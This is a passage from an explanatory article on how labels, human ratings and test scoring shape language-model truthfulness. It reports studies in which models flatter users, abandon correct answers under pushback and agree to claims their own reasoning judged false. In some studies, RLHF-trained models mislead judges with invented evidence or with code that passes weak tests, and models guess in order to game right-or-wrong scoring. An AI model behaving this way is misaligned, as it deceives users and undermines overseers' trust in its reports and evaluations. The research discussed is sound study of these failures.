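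Wrong labels do more damage once a program starts optimising against them. In another of Wahi's projects, people had labelled contract clauses as acceptable or not, but a bug in the software that loaded the labels reversed some of them. One agreement lacked legally required tax clauses, and the software recorded it as compliant. The model being tested correctly reported the omission and lost marks for it. An automatic optimiser, which rewrote the model's instructions to raise its score, then deleted the correct tax rules. A person had originally labelled the agreement correctly, so even good human labels need to be checked again after they are processed.

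The usual safeguard is to compare a sample of the model's labels with human ones. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from scientific peer reviews, people label 300 claims, 37.5% of the total, for this purpose. The paper acknowledges that good agreement can't rule out a bias that the models share with the guidelines people follow. Using a model also saves less labelling work as the stakes rise. To show that a labelling model makes fewer than one error in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 cases with reliable labels from another source, and collecting such labels is the work it was trying to avoid.

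### Forecasting: when the world supplies the label

Some forecasts can be checked against public outcomes without an expert to grade them. For example, the question "Will the central bank raise interest rates this month?" has a fixed date and a written rule for deciding the answer. People bet on thousands of these questions on prediction markets such as Polymarket, and developers can use the results to train models.

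The model researches a question and gives a probability *p*. When the event is settled, the developer sets *o* to 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and computes the *Brier score*, (*p* − *o*)². A lower score earns a higher reward. If the event's true probability is *q*, the average score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the model does best on average by setting *p* equal to *q*. If *q* is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30, where lower is better. Overstating confidence therefore worsens the model's average score, and the label doesn't depend on what anyone wants to hear.

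The results have improved quickly. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested trained models on 1,265 Polymarket questions. No single model had a better Brier score than the market, but simulated bets based on the models' forecasts returned about 10%. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, October 2026) trained a small open model on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions and let it search for its own evidence. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, against 0.256 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is probably too small to rank them, but the small model cost about 5% as much to run.

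The answer to a settled question may already be on the web, so Afifi and colleagues filtered out information published after each question's cut-off date. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) avoids the problem by using questions whose answers didn't exist yet. Some came from prediction markets, and a model wrote others from about 800 web sources, with answers due three to seven days after the forecast. The 680 questions used for reinforcement learning all resolved after training. The model couldn't look up the answers, but even a few days' delay meant that the outcomes arrived too late to reward it during training, so the method relies on rubrics, which are written criteria for grading.

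A single outcome is also a noisy label. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% is perfect, yet three times in ten the event won't happen and training will push the forecast down. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) found that training on outcomes worked less well than training on market prices for unresolved events, and attributed the difference to this randomness. The two experiments used different questions and gave the model different information, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, a market price averages many people's opinions, so it can be a steadier label than one outcome. But that label is again a human judgement, so the model learns the crowd's mistakes along with its knowledge.

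Forecasting provides thousands of questions, enough for the noise to average out. An ordinary forecast also rarely affects the event, so we learn the answer whatever the model predicted. Few high-stakes decisions have both advantages.

| Question | When the answer arrives | When anyone sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank raise rates this month? | Within weeks | Always |
| Will this patient bleed if given the antibiotic? | Days or weeks after the dose | Only if the patient takes it |
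| Will this applicant repay a five-year loan? | Up to five years later | Only if the lender approves it |
| Does this contract support the claim? | Often months or years later | Only if a court or arbitrator rules on it |
| Would this asylum seeker be in danger at home? | Possibly never | Usually only if the person goes back |

A hospital could still collect some fast, clear labels. For example, a model could forecast today how quickly a patient's blood will clot, and a laboratory could measure it tomorrow. Comparing thousands of these forecasts with the results would show whether the model's confidence about clotting is reliable, but not whether the model was right to warn against an antibiotic that the patient never took.

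## Why do human ratings and test scores reward false answers?

Human ratings reward a false answer when raters prefer it to a true one, which can easily happen if they can't check it. Most tests give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Developers rely on ratings and test scores partly because reliable labels are scarce, and training on either makes a model better at whatever the ratings or scores measure.

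### How a rater's choice becomes a model's habit

Suppose a pharmacist writes, "I think this antibiotic is fine with a blood thinner. Can you confirm?" One possible answer agrees, and another explains that the combination can cause bleeding. RLHF, as described earlier, learns from raters' choices between such answers. It does so in two steps:

1. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. Under the widely used Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its score ends up ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the other's.
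2. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The number β measures how hard training pushes.

Neither step checks an answer against the facts. A rater who knows nothing about the two drugs can judge only how an answer sounds, so the reward model learns to score answers by how they sound.

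Suppose the model agreed with the pharmacist 20% of the time before RLHF, and these are the only two answers it gives.

| Training pressure (β) | Model agrees, if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Model agrees, if raters prefer the correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

RLHF can turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. This applies to preferences for true answers as well as false ones, so RLHF makes a model more truthful when raters can recognise the truth.

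Real models can phrase an answer in many ways, so whether training makes agreement more or less common can depend on how strong the training is. Suppose the model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing. Raters prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so careless that raters prefer it only 1% of the time. On average, the ten agreeing answers score slightly lower than the correction, so very light training makes agreement a little rarer. At β = 1, however, training shifts enough probability to the nine preferred versions that agreement rises from 20% to about 25%.

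Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user believed something false. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The reward models therefore scored corrections higher on most questions, but they were wrong often enough to teach a model to agree with some false beliefs.

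### What raters preferred in 2023

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they believe or want to hear, at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

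Sharma and colleagues tested whether human ratings encouraged this by analyzing 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Raters also favored truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. But training can amplify a small preference, as the table shows.

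Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained why the user was wrong above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

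This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. But a capable model might produce similar answers after being trained to maximize such a reward.

The effect on trained models was mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced other kinds. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be its only cause.

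### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. They trained small models on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

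For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general human preferences from a public website where people compare chatbots, and the other on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests.

The researchers then paid 35 people to judge answers about passages and 10 students to judge programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

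| | Passages, general reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but afterward they supported wrong answers with more believable invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often. The increase in misleading answers therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

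It is doubtful how far this applies to ordinary RLHF, because the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment's code cut most of each passage before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded good.

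Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full passages, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer went up while accuracy went down. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward and accuracy still didn't move in opposite directions. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result but perhaps not all of it. They retested only one of the three set-ups and recruited no human judges. The programming experiment had a milder version of the flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

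The original results still illustrate what can happen when a reward can't depend on the evidence. A hospital would create the same situation if it trained a model on medication reviews rated by people who never opened the patients' records.

### An update that users liked

A similar problem reached ChatGPT's users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

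Before the release, OpenAI's standard test results had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release and said it would add such tests.

Users may be worse than hired raters at judging whether an answer is true. A user who holds a false belief may mark down an answer that corrects it because the correction looks wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, but they didn't test this. If they are right, ratings from the pharmacist who thought the antibiotic was safe would be especially likely to teach a model to agree.

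### Newer models under pressure

Human ratings seem to be only part of the explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, including versions from before and after post-training, and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins.

The first is agreeing with a wrong claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model already did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Deferring to a professor is not always a fault, because a professor's opinion is evidence.

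The second is giving up a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason. Pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, this was most common after supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it became more common at every stage. Evidently, supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to give in. Most of the models were small, and all answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so the numbers may not apply to leading models.

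Yao and colleagues also found that post-training made models much less likely to change their answers, including wrong ones. A model that rarely changes its answers is therefore not necessarily truthful, and a pharmacist who correctly points out an error could struggle to get the model to correct it.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and more recent models. A language model played a user who kept arguing for a false belief and never gave it up. The tested model failed if it stated the false belief as a general truth. The failure rates on 100 questions with a false assumption were as follows.

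| | After up to 4 objections | After up to 24 objections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

Few people would argue with a chatbot 24 times, so the first column is a better guide to ordinary use. The figures also include the 2–8% of questions on which the model's first answer didn't contain the correct position. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, but a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

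Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the failures they analysed, so ignorance was often not the cause. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, although its reasoning had identified this as a lie. Such an answer is dishonest as well as false, and teaching the model more about traffic lights wouldn't prevent it.

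Short tests would miss much of this. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used a small set of older sycophancy questions and found a sycophancy rate of 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, method and question type. Newer models also score low on Anthropic's own automated tests. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports an average of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. But those tests measured unprompted praise, agreement and apology, so the scores don't show how either model behaves when a user insists on something false.

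### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Test scores can reward false answers even when the answer key is perfect. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. In the earlier threshold formula, the penalty for an error is 0, so the threshold is 0%.

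OpenAI uses the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses gives about three right answers and 997 false answers, yet it ranks above a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. In OpenAI's published results, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and the newer GPT-5-mini, with reasoning, got 22%, so o4-mini looks slightly better. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 26% wrong and declined to answer about half. Kalai and colleagues later reran both models, first with the ordinary questions and then with an instruction to guess when unsure.

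| Share of questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

When both models guessed, o4-mini lost its lead, so the lead had come from guessing rather than knowledge. With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini gave nearly ten more false answers for each extra correct one. Even without the instruction, more than half of its answers were wrong, so it was too willing to answer for any serious purpose.

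Public tests influence models indirectly, because developers use the scores to decide which data, methods and versions to keep. The incentive to guess is more direct when developers use right-or-wrong scoring as a verifiable reward, because training then makes lucky guesses more likely and never rewards abstaining.

### How popular tests treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests taken from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Nearly all of the tests marked answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In SWE-bench, for example, models try to fix real software, and a model that submits a broken fix gets the same score as one that admits it couldn't find a fix.

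Only WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a 10-point scale, gives some credit for "I don't know". But under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A model could therefore score higher by inventing an answer than by admitting it doesn't know.

Better tests exist, and the project behind one of the four leaderboards runs some of them. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more of these tests won't change much while the best-known scores reward guessing, because a developer who reduces hallucination may rank lower on most leaderboards.

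### What happens when the test states the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test scores errors, which they call an *open rubric*. They compared this with ordinary scoring on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says it doesn't know.

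The researchers first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then added instructions that matched a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for each error. Each cell in the table shows the model's average score alone, followed by its score with the safeguard.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not stated, errors cost 0 (accuracy) | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
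| Scoring not stated, errors cost 1 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| Scoring stated, errors cost 0 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Scoring stated, errors cost 1 | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced the share of questions that each model got wrong (the first row minus the second) from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it also reduced the number of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. If the test deducted more than about half a point for each error, the safeguard would raise every model's score.

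With the scoring stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the instructions told the model never to abstain, so it chose the better of its two answers. The improvement there shows that a second attempt can raise accuracy, but it provides little evidence about abstention.

Stating a penalty also helped without the safeguard. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below the zero they would have got by always abstaining. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that fewer than 90% of a model's answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the model was more than 90% sure. The models adjusted to the stated penalties, but not enough, because they were too confident in their answers.

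These models are about a year old, and the safeguard requires two answers and a comparison instead of a single answer. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, whose newer models look better when tests penalise errors. But the argument that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing is simple arithmetic, and the safeguard reduced false answers from all four companies' models.

### Would stated penalties work outside a test?

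Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a model how harmful an error would be. The pharmacist asks whether the antibiotic is safe, and the model has to work out that a false "yes" could be very harmful. A model could learn to be cautious when a prompt mentions a penalty of 9 points, but still guess when a prompt describes a patient and states no penalty. A hospital could partly solve this by stating a penalty in every request, but it would then have to choose one for each kind of error.

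The proposal also treats every answer as correct, wrong or an abstention. Real answers often include hedges such as "probably safe, but check the dose", and a long report can be mostly right. If the hospital scored a medication review by giving 1 point for each true claim and deducting 99 for each false one, a model could offset one dangerous falsehood by adding 99 true but useless claims, such as "the antibiotic is a medicine". Failing any review with a serious error would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which errors are serious.

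### Has the scoring changed?

Some developers and testers now count errors separately or penalise them. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the same kind of net score, according to Kalai and colleagues. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists wrong answers and abstentions alongside accuracy.

Accuracy is still a common headline figure, however. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 3 launch announcement, which used accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA although the test's designers had not intended this. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which was also in their survey, stopped updating in 2025 without changing how it treated abstention.

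The net score is an improvement, but it penalises every wrong answer equally. A model trained to maximise this score would be expected to tell the pharmacist that the antibiotic is safe even if the model is only 51% sure.

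## Can training reward true statements and admissions of ignorance?

Training can reward both, up to a point. In recent experiments on small open models, rewarding supported claims or answers of "I don't know" cut false or unsupported statements by roughly a third to two-thirds. The trained models still make far too many errors for a hospital to act on their answers without checking them, and the results depend heavily on the program that scores the answers during training.

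### Why mathematics and code came first

Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code because a program can check the final answer or run the tests without evaluating the reasoning. No such check exists for a question like "Is this antibiotic safe for this patient, and why?", because many differently worded answers would be good, and changing a single word can make any of them false.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, used a language model to pick out keywords from good reference answers, then gave higher rewards to new answers that used the same keywords in the same order and had a similar style. This raised scores on tests of following instructions, but it is a poor way to reward truth because contradictory statements can contain the same keywords, as in "The antibiotic slows the breakdown of the blood thinner" and "The antibiotic does not slow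 the breakdown of the blood thinner".

Success in mathematics and code doesn't automatically carry over to facts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested two older reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on questions that call for long answers. Compared with similar models that don't reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1's share of unsupported claims was 10 percentage points higher and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher. The researchers suspect this is because reasoning models learn mainly from mathematics and code.

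### Checking a long answer claim by claim

To reward a long factual answer, developers have to build a checker from a search engine and other language models. For the fifty-claim medication review, it would work like this:

1. One model splits the review into atomic claims.
2. A program searches for documents about each claim.
3. Another model reads the documents and judges whether they support the claim.
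4. A formula combines the fifty verdicts into a single number, which becomes the reward.

In the usual training method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average reward more likely. Each answer has to be checked. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on about 3,900 questions with four answers each, which required nearly 16,000 checks. Their checker originally took about two minutes per answer, which would have added up to 22 days if it checked one answer at a time. They cut the time to under five seconds per answer by running many steps at once.

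### Precision and recall

The formula in the last step matters as much as the verdicts. *Precision* is the share of an answer's claims that are true, and *recall* is the share of the required facts that the answer states. Suppose a complete medication review should state fifty facts. The table scores four possible answers, where *F* is the number of true claims and *T* is the total number of claims.

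| Answer | Precision | Recall | F/(T + 1) | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 claims, 45 true | 90% | 90% | 0.88 | 0 |
| 10 claims, all true | 100% | 20% | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1 claim, true | 100% | 2% | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | undefined | 0% | 0 | 1 |

A reward for precision alone ranks "The patient takes a blood thinner" above a review that states 45 of the fifty facts and makes five errors. A model trained on it could learn to give one safe fact and stop. A common remedy is the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives the review 0.90 and the single fact 0.04. But someone has to list all fifty facts to compute recall.

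Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoid this by counting supported claims instead. Their reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μB,

where *F* now counts the claims that the checker found support for. *B* is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. The researchers used the reward to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested it on six sets of questions.

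| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not lead to short answers here, possibly because the 1 in the denominator gives a single true claim only half a point. Instead, the model drifted off the subject. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance fixed this, and the researchers' main version leaves out the detail term.

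This kind of reward also requires less certainty about each new claim when the answer is already poor. Adding a claim raises the average value of F/(T + 1) whenever the claim's chance of being supported is greater than the answer's current score. The untrained model's typical answer scores about 0.5, so adding any claim with more than a 50% chance of being supported would raise its score on average. The reward also penalizes a false claim that something is safe no more than a wrong date.

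### Rewarding only answers without an error

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a stricter reward. A checker compares the whole answer with web pages that the researchers collected in advance, and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. An answer with one error therefore gets the same score as an answer with twenty. "I don't know" earns 1 because it contradicts nothing.

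The model would earn the most reward by always abstaining, but, as in RLHF, a penalty keeps it close to the original model. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 60% of the time and with "I don't know" 10% of the time. Correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so in the ideal case training removes the wrong answers and preserves the ratio between the other two, giving 75% correct answers and 25% abstentions. If the original model never answered the question correctly but sometimes abstained, only abstentions would remain. When the researchers weakened the penalty too much, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers.

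With a suitable penalty, the small model Qwen3-8B became more selective. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Errors therefore fell by about three-quarters.

On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. The model abstained on the other 55.2%. When told to guess, it got as many right as before training, so training hadn't erased the facts. But about 60% of the answers it gave were still wrong. If a correct answer gained one point and a wrong answer lost nine, the model would have scored far better by abstaining every time.

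### Rewarding facts the model already knows

A checklist lets researchers estimate recall without knowing every relevant fact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build one for each question before training starts. They ask the pretrained model the question eight times, split the answers into claims and check the claims against Wikipedia. They then remove duplicates and unimportant claims from the supported ones and use the rest as the checklist. They also train a small *truthfulness model* on the supported and refuted claims, which scores new claims without looking anything up.

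During training, a program counts how many checklist facts an answer states correctly (*C*), contradicts (*X*) or leaves out (*M*). The reward combines three scores:

- recall = C / (C + X + M)
- precision = C / (C + X)
- truthfulness = the truthfulness model's average score for all claims in the answer

The best version gave truthfulness half the weight and the other two a quarter each, with smaller rewards for readability, format and length. The next table shows how Qwen2.5-14B did on LongWiki, a test of long answers based on Wikipedia. The test estimates recall from the number of supported claims, with 32 counting as full marks.

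| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| All three scores | 55.2% | 68.1% |

Training with the truthfulness score alone nearly halved recall, so the danger of rewarding only caution is real. The combined reward improved precision without this loss, but by less than half of the possible gain. A developer has to choose between these results, and a hospital might well prefer the more precise model.

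After 20 hours of preparation, the method also computes rewards faster than methods that search the web, taking about 2 seconds per answer instead of about 11.

However, the checklist contains only facts the model already states. If none of the eight sample answers mentions the interaction between the antibiotic and the blood thinner, a review that leaves it out can still get full marks for recall. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't teach new facts and could reinforce the original model's mistakes, although the Wikipedia check removes some of them.

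### Rewarding agreement with the evidence

A model can also reach the right diagnosis for reasons that the patient's record doesn't support. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model both for a correct answer and for reasoning that agrees with the evidence, and gives the second reward twice as much weight.

A small checking model scores the reasoning by comparing it with each section of the record. It estimates the probability that the section supports the reasoning and subtracts the probability that the section contradicts it. The reward uses the result furthest from zero, so strong support in one section can outweigh a weaker contradiction in another.

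The researchers trained several models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and tested them on 1,000 other cases. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of diagnoses that were correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. The share that were wrong and contradicted by the evidence fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. The paper counts only these wrong and contradicted diagnoses as hallucinations. Its published figures imply that another 24% of the trained model's diagnoses were wrong even though the checker rated them well supported, down from about 34% before training.

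In law, errors of this kind became more common. On bar exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, which could be chance on such a small test. The share of answers that were wrong but that the checker rated well supported rose from about 7% to about 22%. The model had learned to argue from the evidence more often without becoming much better at reaching the right conclusion. A lawyer would probably find the new errors harder to catch, and Tamo and colleagues warn that well-cited reasoning can look authoritative even when its conclusion is wrong.

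Part of the improvement may also be specific to the checker used in training. The share of diagnoses rated correct and well supported rose by 5 to 30 percentage points across five models when measured with that checker, and by 1 to 16 points with a different one. The researchers suggest that the second checker had less medical knowledge, which may explain some of the difference.

### Three scores instead of two

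For short questions with known answers, a developer can reward a model directly for abstaining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This training reward is essentially the same as AA-Omniscience's net score.

Suppose the model writes two answers to a question, one wrong and one "I don't know". Right-or-wrong scoring gives both the same reward, so neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from them. With three scores, "I don't know" earns more than a wrong answer and less than a correct one. It therefore beats the average here and becomes more likely. If the other answer were correct, "I don't know" would fall below the average and become less likely.

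The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions from CRAG, a test in which the model can read retrieved documents, and then tried it on three other sets of questions. Each cell in the table gives the share of questions answered correctly and then the share answered wrongly.

| Test | No training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 48.8%, 43.5% | 60.3%, 39.5% | 56.6%, 19.4% |
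| Natural Questions | 44.9%, 50.7% | 59.5%, 40.5% | 53.7%, 24.9% |
| HotpotQA | 44.6%, 49.0% | 62.9%, 37.0% | 52.3%, 14.9% |
| MuSiQue | 12.5%, 73.0% | 26.1%, 73.7% | 15.0%, 15.9% |

Trained with three scores, the model gave far fewer wrong answers on every test, and more correct ones than before training. The improvement carried over to questions unlike those in training, including school mathematics, where wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and correct answers rose slightly. But the right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers on all four tests in the table.

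If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the model is more than 50% sure. Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for "I don't know". If "I don't know" earns *r* points and the other rewards stay the same, the break-even confidence is (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Share of answers given that were right |
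|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 76% |

Raising the break-even point from 50% to 75% removed more correct answers than wrong ones. The model became more cautious but only slightly better at choosing which questions to decline. If an error is 99 times as bad as a correct answer is good, "I don't know" should earn 0.98 on this scale. This experiment gives little reason to expect that the model would then answer the right questions, and it might answer almost none.

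Training can make a model abstain even on questions it could answer. One older method trains a model to respond "I don't know" to questions it failed in every one of many attempts. A model trained this way on CRAG abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems and got only 2.4% right, down from 83.0% right before the training.

A poor checker can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple set of rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG's questions and got essentially none right. This is probably because simple rules reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, so the model almost never receives a reward for answering.

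Some leading models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, now often abstain too, but their test scores can't show whether rewards like these are the reason.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

If a model can only answer or abstain, training fixes how confident it must be to answer. A hospital would rather have a model that outputs its confidence, so that the hospital could require 99.99% confidence to accept "safe" and much less to accept "not safe".

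In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train a model to give an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which developers also use to reward forecasts of real events. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c².

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

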